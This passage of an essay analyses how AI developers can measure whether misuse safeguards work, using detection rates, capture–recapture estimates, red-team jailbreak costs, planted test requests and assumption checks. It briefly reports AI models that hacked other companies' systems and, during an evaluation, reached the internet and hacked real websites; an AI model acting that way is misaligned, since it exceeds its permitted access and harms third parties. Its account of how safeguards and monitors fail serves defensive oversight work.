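| 400 | 2.5% | 10 |
| 150 | 10% | 15 |

In the middle row, harms have doubled but the indicator has not changed. This can happen without anyone hiding anything. Suppose a developer notices 5% of the harms on its own service and none of those in other companies' products. If all the harms used to happen on its own service and half now happen in those products, its overall detection probability falls to 2.5%. An expected count of ten is usually enough to detect a doubling of the failure rate, but only if the detection probability stays the same.

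The case in the bottom row may cause more trouble inside a company. The developer has prevented a quarter of the harms and become twice as good at finding the rest, so its count of detected harms is 50% higher. A manager whose bonus depended on a low count would have done better by not improving the detectors.

A count of zero is easier to misread. If harms occur independently, the chance of noticing none in a year is e^(−*hq*), where *h* is now the average number of harms a year. This chance falls to 5% when *hq* is about 3, so a developer that has noticed no harms for a year can be 95% confident that *h* is below about 3/*q*.

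| Detection probability | Highest plausible average after a year with none seen |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 3 a year |
| 50% | 6 a year |
| 5% | 60 a year |
| 1% | 300 a year |

Suppose a developer records no harms in a year. If it notices every harm, then none happened that year, but it may have been lucky. With an average of three harms a year, about one year in twenty would still have none. If the developer notices only one harm in twenty, dozens may have gone unnoticed.

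The states' October lawsuits also accused OpenAI of creating AI models that hacked into other companies. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing what it calls "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to the July incident, according to the Associated Press. That is reassuring if the review would have found nearly every such incident, but much weaker evidence if it would have found only one in twenty. The table gives upper limits, so the true number could be zero in either case, but choosing the right row requires an estimate of *q*.

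### How much drug-safety reporting misses

Many countries ask doctors to report suspected side effects to a national authority, though reporting is usually voluntary. Researchers have measured under-reporting by comparing these reports with the cases they find by monitoring hospitals or general practices directly.

Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies, from 12 countries, of how often drug side effects go unreported. The median study found that 94% went unreported, a figure also cited in *Why are there deadly drugs?* The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%, according to a summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*. These figures imply a median detection probability of 6%, with the middle half between 2% and 18%. Ten reports could then represent about 170 cases at the median, 56 if the detection probability is 18%, or 500 if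 it is 2%.

Doctors are only slightly more reliable at reporting the worst reactions. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median share unreported was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. Of 674 cases over six years, the national programme received reports of only 4%, or about 27. At one Australian centre, by contrast, staff reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions to drugs. Because reporting varies so much between similar illnesses, it would be unwise to apply a single number from medicine to AI.

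Some harms go unreported for mundane reasons. Hailu and Mohammed (2020), in *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia*, found that a third of health professionals did not know how to report a side effect. In Ghana, reports of side effects rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018 (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*). Most of that increase probably came from better reporting, since side effects are unlikely to have become nearly ten times as common in six years.

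AI developers have a large advantage over drug companies because they can search the conversations on their own services, where some harms are visible in the text. Their probability of detecting those harms may be well above 6%, but it could easily be lower for harms that happen later and elsewhere. A doctor usually knows which drugs a patient is taking and has a form for reporting a reaction, whereas a fraud victim has no comparable record showing that a model wrote the message.

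Measuring under-reporting requires a better source to compare the reports with. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared voluntary reports on two eye medicines with the results of a study that actively looked for side effects, adjusting for the number of doses in each. Two incomplete records can still give a rough estimate when nobody has a nearly complete one.

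### Estimating the total from two lists

Suppose that over a year a developer records 120 harms involving its model, police forces and hospitals separately record 50, and 10 cases appear on both lists.

The developer's list includes 10 of the 50 outside cases, or 20%. If the developer noticed the same share of all harms, its 120 cases are 20% of the total, and the total is 120/0.2 = 600. In general:

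estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both

The two lists contain 160 different cases (120 + 50 − 10), so about 440 harms appear on neither. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark one catch, release it, and count the marked fish in the next.

The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a small overlap. By chance alone, the overlap could easily have been 5 or 15 instead of 10, which would have made the estimate 1,200 or 400. Matching errors can also distort the estimate, which would have risen to 750 if staff had removed names for privacy and failed to recognise 2 of the 10 shared cases.

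A larger problem is that the method assumes the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list does not make a case more likely to be on the other. OpenAI's records would probably not meet this assumption, because publicity can put the same case on both lists. The company identified the Florida suspect's account after it learned of the shooting, and found the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account after the shooter's name became public.

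Suppose the true total is 600, but publicity leads the developer to find 30 of the 50 outside cases instead of 10. If the developer's list still has 120 cases, the estimate is 120 × 50/30 = 200, a third of the true total. The large overlap makes the developer's detection look much better than it is.

The estimate can also be too low even when neither list draws on the other, because some harms are easier for everyone to notice. For example, there might be 100 dramatic harms, each with a 50% chance of appearing on each list, and 900 quiet ones, each with a 5% chance.

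| | Dramatic | Quiet | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harms | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| On the developer's list | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| On the outside list | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| On both | 25 | 2.25 | 27.25 |

The formula gives 95 × 95/27.25, or about 330, but the true number is 1,000. Nearly all the overlap comes from the dramatic cases, so the quiet ones have little effect on the estimate. A developer could estimate the two groups separately, but the expected overlap among quiet cases is only about two, which is too small to be of much use.

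Dependence between the lists can also make the estimate too high. If the outside list comes mostly from products that the developer cannot see, the overlap will be too small. An overlap of 4 would give an estimate of 1,500. For AI harms, publicity and severity seem more likely to have the larger effect, so 600 is probably too low. The estimate also leaves out any harm that neither list could have recorded, such as misuse of a downloaded model that nobody traces.

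### Do small AI failures share causes with disasters?

Near misses would make up for some of this missing information if they had the same causes as disasters. Evidence from other industries on whether they do is mixed, and the few public AI cases do not resolve the question.

The Tumbler Ridge shooting is the best evidence that early warnings can be informative. In June 2025, eight months before the shooting, OpenAI's automated system flagged the shooter's account. A human reviewer considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, explained this decision in a letter to the Canadian government. She wrote that OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria, because a user may be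 planning violence without discussing the target, the means and the timing, and that it would have referred the account to the police under the new criteria.

On this account, a review of the June decision could have exposed a weakness that mattered in February, though nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The reason the account was not referred is also disputed. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports claims, which OpenAI denies, that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. A count of unreferred accounts would not show whether the threshold was too strict or management overruled its staff, and the two problems would need different fixes.

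The June event also probably would not have entered the lagging count. If the desired safety outcome was to detect and ban people who broke the rules, the control had succeeded. To record a near miss, OpenAI would have needed to define a broader outcome, such as getting credible threats to the police in time.

In the Florida shooting, by contrast, public reports mention no earlier ban or warning on the suspect's account. Many of the questions Florida quotes, such as when a student building is busiest, would look ordinary on their own. If OpenAI is right that the answers were harmless in themselves, there may have been no small failure to learn from.

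Neither case is a fair test of the general idea, because people searched for warnings only after the killings. Nobody has published how many of the users OpenAI banned for similar reasons went on to hurt no one. A fair test would compare the causes of a sample of near misses with the causes of disasters, as researchers did with Dutch trains that had passed red signals. It would need many disasters to be reliable. Suppose banned users who return under new accounts play a part in 30% of near misses and 30% of disasters. There would still be a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that five disasters included no such user, and the causes could wrongly appear to differ.

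Uneven detection makes it harder to compare the causes of near misses with those of disasters. Suppose 100 near misses come from crude attempts at misuse and 100 from careful ones, and the developer notices 50% of the crude ones but only 1% of the careful ones. Its records would contain 50 crude cases and 1 careful one. If disasters came equally from both, an analyst would see crude attempts behind 98% of the recorded near misses but only half of the disasters, and might wrongly conclude that the two have different mixes of causes. The developer might also spend nearly all its effort on the crude attempts.

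### Two good indicators, one failed control

OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who opened new accounts, but the Tumbler Ridge shooter got past it. Suppose OpenAI had checked its bans with a pair of indicators. The leading indicator might be the percentage of flagged accounts that a person reviewed on time, and the lagging indicator might be the number of banned users whose new accounts OpenAI missed at first but found later. OpenAI has not published such figures, but the letter shows how this user would have affected them. A person reviewed the shooter's first account, so the leading result would have been good. The lagging count would not have included the second account until February 2026, because OpenAI did not know about the account before then.

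The danger is greatest when the control and the count rely on the same detector. If the detector gets worse, more banned users return (*h* rises) and OpenAI notices a smaller share of them (*q* falls), so the count may hardly move. Similarly, if one faulty sensor fed both a storage tank's alarm and its control-room display, the tank could overflow while the display showed a normal level.

Two good results should reassure a manager less if a failing control would often produce them too. Suppose a manager thinks a control has an 80% chance of being sound, and a sound control gives two good results 90% of the time.

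| | Failures are easy to notice | Most failures go unseen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of two good results if the control is sound | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of two good results if the control is failing | 10% | 80% |
| Chance that the control is sound, before the results | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that the control is sound, after two good results | 97% | 82% |

When failures are easy to notice, the calculation is 0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), or 97%. When most go unseen, the last 0.1 becomes 0.8 and the result is 82%. In that case the manager has learned almost nothing from collecting both indicators, because the starting estimate was already 80%, yet the report looks the same as in the first case. HSE's question "would you know when this had happened?" is the right one, but a yes or no is not enough for an AI control, because a developer that would notice 90% of failures and one that would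 notice 5% could both answer yes.

After the shooting, OpenAI promised to improve its detection of returning users. If it then discovered twice the share of past evasions, the lagging indicator, the count of discovered evasions, could double even if the same number of banned users got back in. The leading indicator would still be good, but the lagging one would now be poor. HSE interprets that combination as a sign of an ineffective control.

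## Indicators that need fewer assumptions

Much of the trouble with HSE's pairs arises because the developer must wait for real failures to reach its records. It can rely less on those records by producing some of the evidence itself. It can pay people to attack its safeguards, require stronger controls for more dangerous models, plant test cases in live traffic, or check the assumptions behind its safety case one at a time. Each design removes some of HSE's assumptions but adds new ones.

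### The cost of getting past the safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose model could help an amateur cause large-scale harm. The developer measures its safeguards by how much time an attacker would spend getting past them.

The test needs a set of harmful requests that experts consider typical of the route to that harm, and a red team that earns more by succeeding. Each tester tries to get the requests answered, in any order. A grader scores every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as useful as the model would give without safeguards. Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests the model had fulfilled after a given time. The developer combines the curves and extends them to estimate how much time attackers would need to get more requests fulfilled.

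Account bans need separate treatment, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for vulnerabilities. Each time the developer would have banned a tester, it tells them so, lets them continue, and adds time to their score. Another team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

The developer then converts the lost time into risk with what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. In simplified form:

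extra risk = *a* × *D* × (*P*₁ − *P*₀)

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. *P*₁ is the average chance that an attempt succeeds when the safeguarded model is available, and *P*₀ is that chance when no AI assistant is available. Stronger safeguards lower *P*₁ because attempts take longer and more people give up.

Suppose 20 amateurs try each year, and 5% of those who persist long enough succeed. Each needs 180 answers and can use three a day, so an attempt with an unprotected model takes 60 days. Evading safeguards adds to that time.

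| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist | Successes a year | Extra successes because of the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI assistant | 150 | 4% | 0.04 | None |
| Model without safeguards | 60 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Safeguards that cost 40 days | 100 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Safeguards that cost 10 days | 70 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.21 |

If a tester finds a jailbreak that cuts the evasion time from 40 days to 10, the estimate rises from 0.08 extra successes a year to 0.21, before anyone has been hurt. Continuous testing gives the developer a continuous signal of risk.

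This design does not depend on anyone noticing a real failure. It can handle hazards that adapt, because the testers adapt too, and the developer can repeat it for each new version. But the testers must be at least as good as the attackers, and experts must estimate how many people will try and how long they will persist. If 24% of the amateurs in the example, rather than 12%, would persist for 100 days, the extra risk with the stronger safeguards would be 0.20 instead of 0.08. That error is almost as large as the effect of the new jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A change in the estimate is therefore more trustworthy than its level, provided the experts' inputs stay the same.

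The amateurs in this safety case have less than $30,000 each. FAR.AI's results for the two strongest models on its leaderboard covered attacks costing up to about $14,000, so even those results would not show whether a more expensive attack within an amateur's budget would succeed.

### One month to respond

Clymer and colleagues attach three rules to the estimate. The developer releases a model only if the estimated risk is below a set threshold. After release, the red team keeps attacking and, as real attackers would, searches social media and black markets for jailbreaks. If a forecast shows the risk exceeding the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

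Clymer and colleagues say the month is arbitrary, so they test it with a simulation. Amateurs start their attempts at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak defeats all the safeguards. The risk climbs gradually because each attempt takes a long time. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, which leaves two months to spare. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers practise the response before release.

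The uplift model rests on six stated assumptions:

- an amateur needs at least two weeks to succeed;
- the same number of people try every year, spread evenly over the year;
- attempts are independent of one another;
- the model affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes;
- attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected model;
- attackers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

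The simulation adds three:

- a model whose safeguards have failed is as helpful as one that never had any;
- the rate at which an attacker's chances improve depends only on how good they already are and which model is available;
- the jailbreak does not change how many people try, or when.

Clymer and colleagues accept that some of the first six assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose values that overstate the risk. The last assumption about the simulation is harder to accept, because news of a weakness can attract more attackers. If risk rose in proportion to the number of attempts, four times as many attempts would cut the three months to about three weeks, which is less than the developer's month. New attempts need time to succeed, so the actual delay would be longer, but the margin would still shrink.

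The rule also fails for harms that need only a few answers, which probably include some cyberattacks. An attacker who could do great damage within days of a jailbreak would finish before the developer responded. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats to future work.

### Matching the control to the hazard

HSE's leading and lagging indicators both describe the control. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) pairs a measure of the control with a measure of the hazard. The *key risk indicator* is usually a model's score on a dangerous task, and the *key control indicator* measures how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches a threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching one.

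The developer first sets a risk tolerance, which is the most harm it will accept, ideally expressed as a probability and a severity. (HSE uses "tolerance" differently, to mean only the point at which a reading must go to senior managers.) The developer then models the steps from a capable AI to harm and uses the model to work out how strong the safeguards must be at each level of capability. Any two of the three quantities (tolerance, capability and safeguard strength) determine the third.

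Suppose a developer will accept 0.1 serious harms a year and expects 10,000 harmful requests. Its autumn model is five times as dangerous as its spring model.

| | Spring model | Autumn model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests a year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that an answered request leads to serious harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Answers the safeguards may let through | 100 | 20 |
| Highest acceptable failure rate | 1% | 0.2% |

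A filter that lets through 0.8% of harmful requests is good enough in spring but not in autumn, because the model behind the same filter has become more dangerous. This design accounts for that change, but HSE's pair of indicators misses it, since the lagging indicator would be 80 both times.

When HSE's two indicators disagree, managers look for the reason, whereas a developer whose control indicator falls short of its threshold has to pause development until the safeguards are strong enough. The developer's pair of indicators gives managers a rule for deciding but does not help them diagnose what has gone wrong.

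The weak point is the chain of estimates that connects the two thresholds. If an answered request to the autumn model were five times as likely to cause harm as the developer thought, a filter that just met the 0.2% limit would allow 0.5 harms a year instead of 0.1. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* suggests asking expert panels, for example, which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company rose by ten percentage points. It acknowledges that such links are still hard to establish.

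Campos and colleagues suggest using either a score on a jailbreak test or the number of jailbroken interactions per month as the control indicator. The monthly number includes only the jailbreaks the developer detects, a fault it shares with HSE's lagging count. The test score avoids this fault.

A developer can also change a threshold instead of meeting it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that Anthropic narrowed its threshold for new biological weapons to models that can substitute for scarce human experts. thezvi expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger line. There can be good reasons to change a threshold,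 but the indicator report should show each new value beside the old one, so that managers don't think a model has become safer when the standard has been loosened.

### Test cases in live traffic

A developer could test its live safeguards by sending harmful requests from ordinary-looking accounts, mixed in with real traffic. It would need a set of requests that experts agree the safeguards should stop, and a list of every route requests can take to the model. Since the developer would know how many test requests it sent by each route, it could calculate the share that got through.

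Planted requests could have quickly revealed a fault at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's biological weapons filters did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people used these platforms, mostly for open-ended conversations, and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging.

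Anthropic later had a model search all the messages people had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, and most came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but that it makes other undiscovered gaps more likely.

Both of HSE's indicators could have looked good for all eleven months. Unlogged traffic could not have raised the lagging count, and filter tests on the customer service would have passed. Five planted harmful requests on the first day would have been enough to reveal the problem, because a filter that normally misses 5% of harmful requests has about a one in three million chance of missing five in a row.

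But somebody would have had to send them to the right place. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's previous risk report, in February 2026, had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. A safety team working from its own list of routes might also have left those platforms out of its tests. The list should therefore come from network records of where requests enter.

Planted cases can also measure the detection probability. Suppose authorised testers break the rules on 100 accounts, and reviewers find 30 of them. If the reviewers find 12 real offenders over the same period, there are probably about 40 in total (12/0.3). Unlike the estimate from two lists, this calculation needs no outside records, but it assumes that real offenders are as easy to find as the testers. If they are half as easy to find, the total is about 80.

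The main weakness of planted tests is that the developer can plant only the kinds of misuse it has thought of, so it should keep adding attacks from the red team and from real incidents. It should also keep the planted requests out of its filters' training data, because a filter that has learned the test will do better on it than on anything else. The safeguards must have no way to identify the test accounts. This rules out exempting those accounts from bans, which engineers might be tempted to do. A special setting of that kind caused the original fault at Anthropic.

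### Checks on the assumptions behind a safety case

Leveson starts from the reasons for believing that a system is safe. Engineers list the assumptions behind those reasons and create an indicator for each one that could plausibly fail. For each indicator, they record the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it is false. Leveson wants the response decided in advance because people tend to explain away inconvenient warnings.

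The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, shows why somebody has to check that safety assumptions hold. The aircraft had a collision-avoidance system, but safety also depended on two air traffic controllers being on duty and on airlines training pilots to obey the system when it disagreed with a controller. For some time, only one controller had worked at the centre at night, and the airline involved had not been giving the training, and apparently nobody had been checking that it did.

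Leveson chooses assumptions by asking whether they could fail, without estimating how likely that is. This suits AI controls, where there may be no past data to base a probability on. The table applies the method to some assumptions behind the controls and tests described so far.

| Assumption | How to check it | When | What to do if it is false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filters run on every route to the model | Compare the routes in the network records with the routes the filters cover | Daily | Close the route until the filters run on it |
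| News of a jailbreak does not bring many more attackers | Compare the number of harmful requests before and after | After every public jailbreak | Shorten the one-month limit |
| Testers are at least as skilled as attackers | See how many jailbreaks found in real use the testers already knew | Monthly | Hire better testers and raise the risk estimate |
| Test environments have no internet access | Have a program in each one try to reach an outside address | Before every test | Stop the test and search earlier logs |

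The last row comes from a real failure. As thezvi recounts, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times in an evaluation, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests. A simple connection check could have found the problem the first time it occurred.

Some evidence suggests that the approach is practical. Leveson reports that researchers used a related method at a drinking water plant and identified 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the plant. Managers and staff thought 14 of the signs were important enough to add to their safety system. A similar analysis of NASA's space shuttle management identified 250 risks, most of which did not need continual checking. Neither result shows that the indicators prevented accidents. Leveson also calls her own experience with documenting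 assumptions anecdotal.

Assumption checks do not produce a failure rate, so a manager cannot work out how much harm is getting through, even from a full set of good results. The checks also cover only the assumptions that somebody has written down. For example, if nobody had asked which routes Anthropic's filters were supposed to cover, Anthropic could not have checked whether they covered the feedback platforms.

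### A rebuilt pair for each control

None of the four designs is enough alone, but a developer can combine them and keep HSE's idea of comparing two linked measures. The two measures should rely on different evidence, so that one fault cannot spoil both. The tolerances below are illustrations, since senior managers would have to set their own. The last column uses Leveson's signposts, which are foreseeable changes that should trigger a planned response.

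| Control | Leading measure | Lagging measure | Tolerance: tell senior managers if | Event that voids the reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access tiers | Share of mock applicants with a false identity or purpose whom staff reject | Estimated number of people using the model without approval or outside their approved purpose | Staff reject fewer than 95%, or anyone has access without approval | New tier rules, a new partner with access, or a new model under an old grant |
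| Usage enforcement | Cost to a red team of getting reliable forbidden help, in the weakest subject | Share of planted harmful requests answered on each route, with real cases alongside | The cost falls below the level the risk model requires, or any route answers more than 5% | A new model, filter or policy, or a newly public jailbreak |
| Model update management | Share of live settings that match an approved version | Fall in the score on fixed tasks sent through the live service after a change | Any setting does not match, or the score falls by 3 points | A new hazard rating, a new set of tasks, or a model that recognises more of the tests |
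| Incident response | Share of single functions, such as revoking a key, that meet their time limit in routine tests | Time from the start of a failure to its containment, in real incidents and unannounced drills | Fewer than 95% of functions pass, or containment takes longer than the risk model allows | A new product or partner platform, or the release of a model's weights |

Disagreements between the measures help identify what has gone wrong. If the red team finds the safeguards hard to beat but the system answers planted requests on one route, the safeguards are probably sound but switched off on that route. Anthropic's feedback platforms would have produced this pattern. If the safeguards block every planted request but the red team needs less effort to beat them than before, attackers have probably found something that the planted requests don't cover.

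For access tiers, the developer can have testers misuse some grants. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 such testers, or 80%, and also find 4 real offenders, the estimate is 5 real offenders in total. This does not cover people who get in without a grant, as the Mythos Preview group did, so the developer has to look for them separately in its security logs and outside tips. If staff reject nearly every mock applicant but people still get in without a grant, the vetting is not the problem.

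The lagging measure for incident response counts time from the start of the failure because a developer can find a problem late and still contain it quickly. The Next Web reports that a few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers obtained a key that gave them access to its models, including Mythos Preview. This was probably the leak that Bloomberg reported in April. Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of receiving a tip, but the contractors' route in had been open for several weeks. A measure that started with the tip would leave out those weeks and make the response look excellent.

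When one of the events in the last column happens, the report should show a blank until the developer has a new reading, because the old figure describes a control that no longer exists. Some blanks could be filled quickly. If a filter misses 4% of planted requests, the developer could send 250 in a day and expect about ten misses, enough to notice if the rate had doubled. Real incidents accumulate much more slowly, so figures based on them might stay blank for most of the two months a version is in use. Managers may find that frustrating, but a blank is more accurate than a reassuring figure from the previous model.

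The developer should also report, beside these measures, how many legitimate users and harmless requests it turns away.

### What developers publish

In 2025, developers' safety policies contained almost none of the numbers needed for this table. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the policies of 12 companies that December. No company scored above 10% on measurable thresholds for deployment safeguards, and none committed to a target such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. OpenAI scored 75% for describing its targets in words, because it distinguished between resisting jailbreaks, monitoring use, and restricting access to vetted users.

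OpenAI's 2026 system cards include filter detection rates and refusal rates on jailbreak tests, which are close to the table's measures for usage enforcement. But OpenAI reports these rates at a model's release, so they do not show whether the safeguards still work as well a month later.

Anthropic (2026) gives half-yearly counts of bans and appeals but does not estimate how much misuse went undetected. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) presents misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to judge how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each. Case studies like these can show how people misuse a model, but not how often.

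Anthropic's risk reports, published in February and August 2026, are more revealing. The August report covers the company's classifiers, later monitoring of conversations, access controls and bug bounty programme, and it discloses the missing filters on the feedback platforms. thezvi, who often criticises Anthropic's arguments, was glad that the company disclosed so much that it did not have to.

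Other companies may disclose less. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on information sharing, and three got grades in the B range and six in the D range. These grades cover much more than safety indicators, so they are only a rough guide.

Secrecy sometimes has a good reason. The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) leaves out company secrets and some details that could help attackers. But outsiders then have to take the company's word for its conclusions. In a 2026 letter about three incidents, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had withheld the logs, so nobody outside the company could evaluate its claim that production safeguards would have prevented the incidents. An outside reviewer could check such claims without making the logs public. The trust that oversees Anthropic can order an external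 review of the company's risk reports, but according to thezvi it had not done so for the August report.
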